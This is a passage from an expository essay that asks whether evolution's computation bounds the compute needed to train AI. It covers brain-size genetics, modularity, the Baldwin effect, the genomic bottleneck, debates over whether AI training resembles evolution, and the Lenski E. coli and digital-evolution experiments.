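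This would follow if evolution enlarged brains mainly by lengthening a shared schedule of growth. Suppose the cells of one region double in number 10 times before they become neurons, and those of another double 20 times. If the whole schedule becomes 10 per cent longer, the first region gets one extra doubling and the second gets two, so the first becomes twice as large and the second four times as large. The cortex, the outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, forms late, so a mutation that lengthens the schedule could enlarge the cortex most, even though the mutation isn't specific to the cortex.

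However, Robert Barton and Paul Harvey found in 2000 that groups of connected regions have also changed size independently of the rest of the brain. Selection could therefore adjust the size of particular systems as well as that of the whole brain.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the neurons in many mammals' brains and found about 86 billion in a human's, roughly what they would expect in a primate brain of that size. Primates pack neurons unusually tightly. By the scaling rule for rodents, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 35 kilograms, while a human brain weighs about 1.5. Our ancestors had this dense packing long before they were human. A chimpanzee has roughly 28 billion neurons by the same group's estimates, so humans have about three times as many, a difference of fewer than two doublings.

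The total number of neurons is not enough, though. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Its cortex has about 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in the human cortex.

Geneticists have found some of the genetic changes that may have enlarged the human cortex. *ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene and arose about five million years ago, after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in 2015 that it increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons. When they introduced it into mouse embryos, the normally smooth cortex sometimes developed folds. They later traced this effect to a single-letter change in the gene's DNA that alters the end of its protein. In 2020, members of the same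 group found that the gene also enlarged the cortex of marmoset fetuses. They ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

Two research teams reported in 2018 that the *NOTCH2NL* genes, which are also partial copies of an older gene, have a similar effect. These genes delay the point at which dividing cells become neurons, so the cells can produce more neurons in total. People missing the stretch of DNA that contains these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones. The stretch contains other genes too, so it isn't certain that *NOTCH2NL* is responsible.

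These discoveries show that one mutation can greatly affect the number of neurons, but not that a few mutations were enough for human intelligence. Three million years ago, long after *ARHGAP11B* appeared, our ancestors' brains were still about the size of an ape's. The crucial DNA letter may have changed later, or the gene's effect may have depended on other mutations. A larger brain also required changes to childbirth, diet and childhood.

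The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Roughly half of those changes occurred in the human lineage, and most of them probably had no effect. Selection may have added far less information than these changes contain. At 25 years per generation, six million years is about 240,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 30 kilobytes. At the tenth of a bit per generation that Worden assigns to the nervous system, it could have added at most three kilobytes. The looser limit of Hledík and colleagues would allow more, so these figures are not firm upper bounds.

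By the earlier rough estimate, the brains of apes and early humans performed about 2 × 10^33 FLOP in those six million years, a fifty-millionth of the evolution anchor. Counting every animal alive during those years, at Cotra's rate, raises the total to only 2 × 10^39 FLOP, or about 2 per cent of the anchor. But both totals cover only the change from an ape's brain to a human's. A developer who had to start without the growth rules, the tightly packed neurons or the cortex would face a much longer search.

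### Faster evolution when goals change

If development makes some useful changes easy, evolution must have produced that kind of development. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied one way this could have happened in computer experiments published in 2005 and 2007, changing the goal of evolution every few generations. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes the experiments and explains the results mathematically.

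In one experiment, the organisms were electronic circuits with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One goal was to output 1 if the first two inputs differed and the last two also differed. The other was to output 1 if the inputs in at least one of those pairs differed. The goal switched every 20 generations, but both goals required the circuit to compare the same two pairs.

Evolution with a fixed goal produced compact circuits whose parts did not have separate jobs. Changing goals usually led to modular circuits, with two parts that each made one comparison and a third that combined the results. Populations also solved the problem in fewer generations with changing goals, and the speed-up was larger for harder problems. It grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed with a fixed goal, so a problem that takes 1,000 times as long as another with a fixed goal should take only about eight times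 as long with changing goals.

A small version of the 2009 model explains how changing the goal can help. An organism has two adjustable numbers, a and b. The first goal requires a + b = 1, the second requires a − b = 1, and large numbers have a slight cost. Suppose that a population starts at a = 0 and b = 0:

- **Fixed goal.** Under the second goal alone, a population that has reached the line a − b = 1 moves along it very slowly, because every point on the line meets the goal and only the slight cost distinguishes them.
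- **Changing goals.** The first goal takes the population to a = ½, b = ½. The second then takes it quickly to a = 1, b = 0, which satisfies both.

The final solution is modular because the output depends on only one of the two inputs. It is slightly less fit than the best solution to either goal alone, so modularity slowly disappears if the goal stops changing. The search is faster because the second goal supplies information that the first one lacks. Two unrelated goals usually share no good solution, in which case switching between them leaves the population good at neither.

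Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, found that circuits evolved under changing goals needed only one or two mutations to adapt to a goal they had faced before. Circuits evolved under a fixed goal needed about five times as many mutations and a dozen times as many generations. The advantage extended to new goals built from similar parts. On randomly chosen goals, however, circuits evolved under changing goals adapted no faster than the others, and sometimes more slowly.

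### Evolution as a form of learning

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that these results are examples of learning. A learning program generalises when it finds a pattern in its training examples that helps it do well on examples it has never seen. Evolution could do the same if past environments shaped development in ways that also helped in new ones. *Evolutionary Connectionism* calls this much more than a superficial analogy, because selection can strengthen interactions between genes in the same way that simple learning rules strengthen connections between neurons.

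Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues tested the idea in *How evolution learns to generalise* (2017), using simulated organisms whose genes switched one another on and off. They drew the organisms as insects with four features, such as wings and antennae, and defined eight target bodies that combined the features in different ways. The population evolved towards only three of the targets, alternating between them. The researchers then gave the evolved gene networks random starting conditions and recorded which bodies the networks produced.

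| Condition | Bodies that development came to produce |
|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | One compromise that matches none of the three |
| Target changes every 40,000 generations | The three past targets and, less often, three new ones |
| Target changes every 4 million generations | Only the first target |
| Target changes every 20,000 generations, with a cost for each connection between genes | All eight targets, including five new ones |

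The connection cost worked like a standard machine-learning technique that penalises complicated models so that they don't memorise their training examples. Organisms that evolved with the cost also adapted faster when Kouvaris and colleagues gave them new targets. If the connection cost was too high, evolution learned nothing useful.

These results depend on the experimenters' choice to build each set of goals from a few shared parts, a pattern that modular development can exploit. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* also used alternating targets, in simulations of hosts and parasites, but modularity did not evolve under any of the settings it tried. AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025) describes simulations of many populations in many environments, where changing the environment helped some populations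 reach higher fitness peaks and hindered others. Natural environments plausibly share parts, since animals must find food and avoid predators in all of them, but nobody has measured how much this sped up evolution.

### Can selection favour evolvability?

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that there was no good evidence that selection favours evolvability, or that features such as modularity exist because they make evolution easier. Mutation and drift could have produced many such features even if they brought no benefit.

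Evolvability is hard to select for because selection acts on present advantages. Suppose a gene variant gives each of its carriers' offspring an extra one-in-a-million chance of a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent. Within a couple of generations, recombination typically separates the variant from the mutations it helped to produce, so its average advantage is only about 2 in 100 million. In a population of 10,000, drift overwhelms advantages much smaller than about 1 in 10,000, so the variant's fate would depend almost entirely on chance. Selection for evolvability could be stronger in huge populations that reproduce without recombination, but large brains did not evolve in such populations.

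Lynch argues convincingly against the idea that selection prepared animals for future needs, but evolvability can also be a by-product of something useful now. Gerhart and Kirschner think that exploratory processes spread because they helped individual embryos survive accidents and changing conditions. In the simulations by Kouvaris and colleagues, more and less evolvable lineages don't compete, and a mutation is accepted only if it helps in the current environment. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for performance and for having few, short connections. These networks became more modular and more evolvable than those selected for performance alone. This doesn't prove how animal development evolved, but it shows that evolvability can increase without foresight or strong selection for it.

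### What fly wings reveal about mutation and selection

If development channels evolution, species should differ most in the traits that mutation changes most easily. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, using more than 50,000 wings from fruit flies and their relatives. They recorded the positions of 12 points where veins meet and compared the variation that new mutations cause with the differences between species. The aspects of wing shape that mutation changed most also tended to differ most between species, and mutational variation accounted for about 92 per cent of the differences in how much each aspect had evolved.

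Wings evolved far too slowly for a shortage of mutations to have held them back, which counts against the obvious explanation that evolution went where mutations were available. New mutations create as much variation in 187 generations as evolution produced between species in a million years. At ten generations a year, wings changed at less than a ten-thousandth of the rate that mutation and drift would produce without selection.

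Brändén and De Lisle (2026), in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, suggest that fly wings stay much the same because mutations that alter wing shape often harm something else as well, so selection removes them. They placed each fly with a mate and a rival, then used eye colour to identify the parents of 91,632 offspring. Flies with unusual wing shapes, especially males, had fewer offspring. The wing shapes themselves were probably not the reason, since flying matters little in a laboratory vial and 29 flies without certain wing veins bred about as well as normal ones.

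Their model predicts how much species should differ after a very long time:

variation between species = G / (2αN)

Here G is the genetic variation within a species, α is the strength of selection against unusual wings, and N is the population size that determines how strong drift is. The prediction matches real flies if N is about 140, although the uncertainty range extends to nearly 5,000. Some estimates of N for fruit flies are above a million, which would make the predicted variation about 7,000 times too small. Brändén and De Lisle suggest that the best wing shape may have changed over time, and still think development is needed to explain why some aspects of shape vary more than others.

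Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, proposes more simply that selection acts only on size. Mutations that change size also change shape, so selection on one trait limits the others. *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, by contrast, found no evidence that such side effects had constrained wings. Houle and colleagues also raised the possibility that selection shaped the pattern of mutations instead of the other way round, but noted that most detailed models made this doubtful.

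There is good evidence that the bias is old. *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* measured it in a fly from a different family, whose last common ancestor with fruit flies lived about 64 million years ago. These measurements accounted for 76 per cent of the pattern of mutational variation in fruit flies, but only 38 per cent of the pattern of differences between species. Development therefore seems to influence the direction of evolution, but none of these studies shows that it made evolution faster or wings better.

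### The time it took to build the machinery

Because the evolution anchor starts with the first neurons, it leaves out about five-sixths of the 3.5 billion years since life began. Much of the machinery of development evolved in that period. Gerhart and Kirschner report that 23 per cent of mouse genes have relatives in bacteria and similar microbes, and a further 29 per cent have relatives in fungi, plants or other complex life outside the animal kingdom. More than half of a mouse's genes therefore belong to families older than any nervous system.

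The computation in this earlier evolution is hard to estimate in FLOP. Counting one FLOP per second for each of 5 × 10^30 microbes over 2.9 billion years would give about 5 × 10^47 FLOP, nearly five million times the evolution anchor. The rate of one FLOP per second is arbitrary, and most of the computation would go into chemistry that an AI developer doesn't need. But the estimate shows that Cotra's allowance for the precursors of neurons could be far too small if a developer had to repeat the evolution of those precursors.

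AI developers have simpler ways to get some of the same benefits. GPT-3 has 96 layers of the same design, and an engineer could add another by changing one number, much as a mutation can add neurons by prolonging cell division. Training then adjusts the new layer's connections to fit the rest of the network, so nobody has to specify them. If substitutes like these are good enough, leaving out the early history of life weakens the bound only slightly.

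The bound may be even looser than the count suggests, because most of the counted time came after the basic machinery existed. Animals had much of it by the start of the Cambrian, about 540 million years ago, yet human intelligence took almost all of the time since then to evolve. A shortage of mutations may not have been the main reason for the delay. Houle and colleagues cite work by Lynch which found that even the human skull, a fast-evolving structure, changed far more slowly than mutation would have allowed. If the same is true of the traits behind intelligence, a developer who selected for them directly could avoid much of the delay. But skulls and wings vary in size and shape all the time, whereas a new kind of brain circuit might have required a very rare mutation.

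## How learning within a lifetime changes the search

Experience keeps changing an animal's brain after development has built it, so evolution and learning form two nested searches. In the outer search, mutation and selection change genomes over many generations. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares this search to trial-and-error learning in which the only reward is the number of offspring. In the inner search, a single animal adjusts the connections between its neurons. Those adjustments are lost when it dies, and its offspring start again from their genomes.

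Nearly all the computation in the evolution anchor belongs to the inner search. A program could copy and mutate a nematode's genome of about 10^8 letters in roughly 10^8 steps, but running the worm's nervous system for two weeks takes about 10^10 FLOP. For a human, running the brain takes over 10^14 times as much computation as copying the genome. Selection uses very little of this activity. If an animal can leave between 0 and 15 offspring, counting them gives at most four bits, whether its brain performed 10^10 FLOP or 10^24.

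### How learning turns a peak into a slope

Learning can affect evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now known as the Baldwin effect. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* divides it into two parts. Learning can make an incomplete instinct useful, so selection can favour it. But learning takes time and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment instinct tends to replace it over many generations.

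*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated the effect with a deliberately extreme example. An organism's brain has 20 possible connections, and one gene controls each. The brain is useful only if all 20 settings are right, which is true of one combination in 2^20, or 1,048,576. An organism with 19 right settings is no fitter than one with none, so the fitness landscape is flat except for a single spike.

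Each gene has three versions. Version 1 gives the right setting, 0 gives the wrong one, and ? leaves a switch that the organism can set for itself. During its life, an organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its switches and stops if it finds the right combination. Its fitness is

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

where g is the number of guesses it used. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed, so its fitness is always 1. An organism without any 0s does better if it has fewer switches to guess:

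| Number of ? genes | Chance that a guess is right | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 20 |

Learning lets selection favour each step from 15 undecided genes down to none. Without it, only the genotype in the last row would have a fitness above 1.

Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. Only about three of these organisms would have no 0s. Belew (1990) calculated in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* that about two would find the right combination, which was enough for selection to act on. Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the 0s disappeared within about 20 generations, leaving 55 per cent of genes as 1 and 45 per cent as ?.

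The remaining question marks declined much more slowly, because an organism with only a few switches to set does nearly as well as one with none. Learning can therefore also slow evolution by hiding genetic differences from selection. In *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, Keesing and Stork (1990) found that simulated networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

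### Guesses instead of organisms

Hinton and Nowlan argued that one learning trial can help evolution almost as much as producing and testing a new organism, with much less effort. They also reported that evolution without learning never solved their problem. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari found that it can be solved without learning in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014). They ran 100 simulations, each with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn, and the right genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of them. Hinton and Nowlan had expected mating to break up the right combination of genes faster than selection could spread it. But in this model an organism with the right genotype has about two offspring that share it, so the genotype spreads quickly once it appears.

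A larger population without learning was about as fast as Hinton and Nowlan's learners:

| | With learning | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms per generation | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Generations | About 20 | About 28 |
| Total organisms | 20,000 | 2.8 million |
| Combinations tried | Up to 20 million | Up to 2.8 million |

Learning reduced the number of organisms by a factor of 140 but may have increased the number of combinations tried about sevenfold. This still benefits animals, because a guess takes far less food and time than raising another animal. But a developer pays for computation and could test each genotype with a single trial. Learning by random guessing would mostly move the search from generations into lifetimes, and could increase the computation a developer needs.

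The benefit also depends on how many guesses an organism gets. Belew points out that Hinton and Nowlan carefully matched each organism's 1,000 guesses to the 1,024 possible combinations of ten undecided genes. Santos and colleagues calculated that with 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even an unlimited population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Learning can save computation if it uses better feedback. Suppose an organism has ten undecided switches and notices a small improvement whenever it sets one correctly. It can test them one at a time and finish in about ten trials instead of a thousand. Hinton and Nowlan made the same general point, but noted that an organism must already be able to recognise success. Evolution had to produce signals such as pain and hunger before animals could learn from them.

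It is unclear how much the Baldwin effect mattered in nature. Santos and colleagues found no convincing case of a learned trait that later became genetic. Hinton and Nowlan thought the effect would matter little if fitness landscapes already had slopes that evolution could climb without learning, and many of the landscapes biologists have measured do have such slopes.

### The genomic bottleneck

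The human genome is too small to list all of a brain's connections, so it has to encode rules for growing them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and estimates that identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes 37 bits. A full list for 10^14 synapses would therefore take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A nematode's genome has room for a full list. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table of all possible connections among a worm's 302 neurons needs about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

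The rules in a genome also govern how experience changes connections, but they can produce impressive behaviour without much learning. Zador's examples include colts, which walk within hours of birth, and deer mice, which dig their species' type of burrow even when raised by foster mothers of another species.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability a small genome can pass on. They used a network with 636,010 parameters that recognised handwritten digits, and a much smaller network that served as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers repeatedly trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to imitate the resulting connections, and used it to generate the next large network.

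A genome network with only 1,973 parameters eventually produced a large network that recognised 94 per cent of new digits before any training. A network fully trained from a random start reached 98 per cent. In a similar experiment with colour photographs, the generated network scored 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent for a fully trained one. The generated network began training with higher accuracy than a random start would give, but it did not learn any faster.

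These results show that a short set of rules can describe a capable network, but not how much computation evolution would need to find those rules, because the researchers used gradients at both levels. The researchers also put what each large network had learned back into its genome, which animals can't do.

The bottleneck also means that an AI developer would have to discover at most 6 × 10^9 bits of rules to reproduce a newborn human brain. Evolution used nearly all of the computation counted in the evolution anchor to find those rules.

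### Evolving a better starting point

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the starting parameters of small networks that learned facts such as "a canary can fly". In each generation, they trained every network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) and selected the three that performed best afterwards. They made the next generation by copying those networks' parameters from before training, with small random changes, so offspring inherited none of what their parents had learned.

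A network with random starting parameters needed 1,597 epochs on average to learn the task. After 4,000 generations, an evolved network needed only 148, although it was no better than a random one before training. However, combining evolution with training failed on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The networks kept the pole upright for about five time steps, no longer than untrained networks, while gradient-based training and evolution each reached the maximum of 1,000 steps when used alone.

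The journal *eLife* published the paper with an assessment that rated the study useful but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer considered it implausible that a genome could pass on every connection strength, and asked for a comparison without selection to find out how much selection had contributed. This reviewer also thought a realistic test would evolve networks on many tasks and then teach them a different one. The other reviewer noted that earlier researchers had developed nearly the same method, and suspected that the results depended heavily on settings such as the number of training epochs.

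Evolving faster learning also took a lot of computation. If the population stayed at 100 networks, evolution used 100 × 4,000 × 100, or 40 million, epochs to save each later learner about 1,450. About 28,000 networks would have to learn the task before the epochs saved matched the epochs used. In nature, this can still reduce the total amount of learning needed, because every new animal has to learn again. An AI developer can train one network and copy it, and so has much less reason to use computation to find a better starting point.

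### Whether AI training resembles evolution or a lifetime

AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that evolution is a poor model for AI training because each generation has to start learning again. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then takes one step and discards what the brain learned. AI developers put most of their computation into one large model and keep every update. Pope mainly aims to show that AI need not repeat the sudden rise in human abilities, but his argument also suggests that the evolution anchor is a very loose bound.

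Developers also start again when they train a new model from scratch, as Pope acknowledges, but they lose much less. If each model uses ten times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the latest.

The figure of 1.2 billion probably overstates evolution's waste, because a lifetime also tests how well a genome can build a learner. An automated search for a better learning algorithm needs such tests too, though these can often be shorter than a lifetime.

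Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues that developers won't need this kind of search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training of a model, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution. The argument rests on several observations:

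- **Precedent.** People designed aircraft without evolving them, and also wrote the learning algorithms that AI uses.
- **Simplicity.** Automated search is most useful for programs that are complicated but quick to test, such as image recognisers. Learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles but take a long time to test.
- **Slow feedback.** If a new algorithm needs weeks or months to show what it can learn, an automated search gets very little information per year.
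- **Running costs.** A search might build a sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, when ordinary code could do the same job far more efficiently.

If Byrnes is right, the computation needed for training should be closer to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor. Engineers would still need experiments to find a good algorithm, but Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design as it used for the final training run. Even if 100,000 researchers each spent 30 years on the search, their brains would perform only about 10^29 FLOP.

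One commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that automated searches had already discovered learning algorithms, including one that AI researchers had invented earlier. Byrnes replied that people had designed the search to include that algorithm among its options. The result contained at most 104 bits of new information, and the rest was human-written code.

Another objection concerned GPT-3, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input without changing its parameters. The procedure it uses to do this emerged during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, without anyone writing it. On this view, pretraining does part of what evolution did, and the model's response to its input corresponds to learning within a lifetime. Byrnes answered that GPT-3 couldn't keep expanding its knowledge this way, partly because it could take in only a limited amount of text at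 once. Later models can take in hundreds of times as much, which weakens that answer.

Zador's position lies between these views. An artificial network usually starts with random connections, so its training must supply both what evolution gave an animal and what the animal learned. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked whether gradient-based training corresponds to the brain's learning rule rather than to natural selection. Charlie Steiner replied that evolution could become the better comparison if much of what future AI systems learn is how to learn.

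Pretraining probably combines the roles of evolution and lifetime learning. Engineers supply the design and the learning rule, while training produces both knowledge and further ways of learning. The computation in one human lifetime is therefore an unreliable estimate of what training requires, but developers don't necessarily have to match all of evolution's computation. A commenter who expected training to discover most of the learning procedure still estimated that it would take about 10^33 operations, eight orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

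### Culture as a second inheritance

For most of the history of nervous systems, genes were almost the only way to pass useful information to later generations. Some animals learn from one another, but humans do so on a far larger scale. Through language and teaching, people can pass on some of what they learn before they die, and later generations can build on it.

Belew added a simple form of culture to Hinton and Nowlan's model. If a parent found the right combination, its offspring guessed each undecided switch correctly 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. With ten undecided switches, this raises the chance of guessing them all correctly from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 165. The population found the solution sooner, but selection for version 1 of each gene weakened. About 80 per cent of genes were still undecided when the population began its slow move towards instinct.

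Who received the help also mattered. Two randomly chosen members of the next generation benefited less than a successful parent's own offspring, because most randomly chosen members had a 0 that made success impossible. But helping 16 random members worked better than helping only offspring.

Cooperation can have a similar effect without learning. Houghton simulated organisms in groups of four, where a group succeeded if, for each of 20 genes, at least one member had the right version. The average number of right versions per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16, then more slowly, because at 16 a group succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Without cooperation, the population didn't find the solution. Houghton thinks cooperation is more likely to help behaviour and thinking evolve than organs such as eyes, since four animals can't share parts of an eye.

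Pope estimates that culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. The estimate assumes that one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives, and that an update in the brain carries at least as much information as a generation of selection. Both assumptions are guesses, but human abilities have grown much faster than genetic change alone could explain.

Human culture developed using only a small fraction of evolution's computation. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and at 10^24 FLOP per lifetime, their brains would have performed around 10^35 FLOP in total, a millionth of the evolution anchor. Yet many of the abilities people want from general AI, such as mathematics and engineering, depend on culture as well as genes. A rerun of evolution that stopped at the first modern human brains would not yet have produced these abilities, but developers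 can give an AI system much of the culture they depend on as text.

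## What evolution experiments measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from theory, simulations and comparisons between living species, but biologists can also run evolution in a laboratory and count the generations and organisms it takes to produce a new trait. Richard Lenski started the longest such experiment in 1988 with 12 flasks of nearly identical *E. coli* bacteria, whose descendants are still evolving.

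### Twelve flasks since 1988

Every day, a researcher moves 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid with a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out (Lenski, 2023, *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*). Each population ends the day with about 5 × 10^8 cells. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so all new variety comes from mutation. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later to compare them with their descendants or let them evolve again.

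The experiment spent three years in Texas and then returned to Michigan State University. *Return of the coli* (Barrick 2025) reports that it restarted there in September 2025 at 82,000 generations and had reached 82,500 by November. By then the 12 populations had produced about 7 × 10^13 cells in total.

To measure fitness, the researchers put evolved bacteria and their ancestor in the same flask for a day and compare how much each grows. If the evolved bacteria double nine times while the ancestor doubles six times, their fitness is 9/6, or 1.5. In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues found that average fitness over 50,000 generations closely followed a simple formula:

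fitness = (1 + 0.00515 × t)^0.095

Here t is the number of generations. The formula gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. It has no upper limit, but in the long run each tenfold increase in generations raises fitness by only about 24 per cent. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that this formula fitted the data much better than one that levels off.

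The slowdown has at least two plausible causes. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, a helpful mutation adds less to the fitness of bacteria that are already well adapted, and helpful mutations also compete with each other. Without gene exchange, two that arise in different cells can't be combined, so one lineage eventually displaces the other, and the lost mutation has to arise again. We can't tell from the fitness curve alone how much each cause matters. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that very different models produce a similar curve, including models in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits.

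*The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) tracked mutations directly by sequencing DNA from all 12 populations every 500 generations. Several helpful mutations were usually competing at once, even late in the experiment, so the bacteria had not run out of improvements. In most populations, two types of bacteria also coexisted for thousands of generations, although Lenski had chosen a single food and a low cell density to discourage this.

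The latest work mostly supports this account. In *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated fitness per day instead of per generation. The long-term trend stayed the same, but the ranking of the 12 populations changed at almost every time point.

In a 2024 study, Minako Izutsu and colleagues diluted *E. coli* populations by different amounts each day for 150 days. Populations diluted 1,000-fold gained more fitness than those diluted 8-fold. If both regrow to the same size, the first group produces only about 14 per cent more cells per day, but it goes through ten generations instead of three. This is some evidence that when helpful mutations are common, as they were here, a search can progress faster by spreading its organisms over more generations.

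### How one population evolved to eat citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* reports that the liquid contains far more citrate than this requires, with about 12 times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *E. coli* normally can't use citrate as food when oxygen is present. Its gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, *citT*, is active only without oxygen.

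After about 31,500 generations, one of the 12 populations had evolved a weak ability to grow on citrate. A stretch of DNA had been duplicated, placing a second copy of the *citT* gene next to a genetic switch that works in oxygen. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that stronger variants had appeared by 33,000 generations and increased the population several-fold, making the flask visibly cloudier. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by 75,000 generations.

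The cause may have been an extremely rare mutation, or an ordinary one that worked only in cells already carrying certain earlier mutations. The number of mutations already favoured the second explanation. At typical rates for *E. coli*, the population had produced about a billion mutations, while its genome allows only about 14 million single-letter changes, so most of these had probably occurred dozens of times. But duplication of a particular stretch of DNA could be much rarer than a single-letter change.

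Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague tested the two explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different times and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells descended from the original ancestor or 9 × 10^12 descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often. The population had therefore acquired at least one preparatory mutation by about generation 20,000.

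Later work suggests that the preparation was an adaptation in some of the bacteria to feed on acetate, a waste product of the others, which changed their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial instead of harmful. Timing also mattered, because a weak citrate user that arose early would probably have lost out to bacteria with more helpful mutations. Such mutations had become rare by generation 31,000.

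In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich showed that *E. coli* could evolve the same ability much faster. They grew bacteria on citrate with little or no other food, so that even a weak ability to use it was a large advantage. They isolated 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations and later improvements took about 100, over 300 times fewer than Lenski's bacteria needed. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait had seemed rare only because of the conditions in the long-term experiment.

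Blount and Lenski replied that the data were sound but the interpretation was wrong. They had claimed only that the trait's evolution depended on the population's history in the flasks of the long-term experiment, not that the trait was hard to evolve under every condition. The comparison between early and late bacteria under the same conditions supported this claim. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, judged the dispute more about semantics than science. The dispute has continued, and *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that strains differ in how much they have to change. The citrate transporter expels another useful nutrient, succinate, and Lenski's strain needs a further mutation to recover it, but the common laboratory strain K-12 doesn't.

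The two results are compatible. When glucose was the main food, a slight ability to use citrate gave little advantage, and evolution depended on rare preparatory changes. When citrate was the main food, selection could favor a slight ability immediately. A developer who chooses what to reward could therefore avoid much of a natural search. But Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested bacteria without the *citT* gene, and none evolved the trait, so stronger rewards could not make up for a missing gene on that timescale.

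### Rewarding the steps towards a complex function

A computer experiment measured the effect of rewards more precisely. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes populations of 3,600 small programs that copied themselves with occasional errors. Each program started with 50 instructions and could at first only reproduce. A program that performed certain logical operations earned extra computing time, which let it reproduce faster.

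The hardest operation, called EQU, compares two strings of 32 zeros and ones and marks every position where they match. The only logical instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. Performing EQU takes at least five NAND steps in the right arrangement. A program that managed it ran 32 times faster, while eight simpler operations earned between 2 and 16 times the original speed. Lenski and colleagues then removed some of these rewards:

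| Operations that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler operations | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

EQU evolved in at least one population whichever one or two rewards were missing, so no single simpler operation was essential. But it never evolved in the 50 populations that received no reward for simpler operations, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in populations with those rewards. If only the number of genotypes tested mattered, EQU would have evolved in about 33 of the 50.

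The successful routes were long and indirect. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU appeared after 111 steps, of which 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed a simpler operation and cut fitness by more than half, but when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU stopped working. An algorithm that accepted only improvements would have missed this route, although it might have found another.

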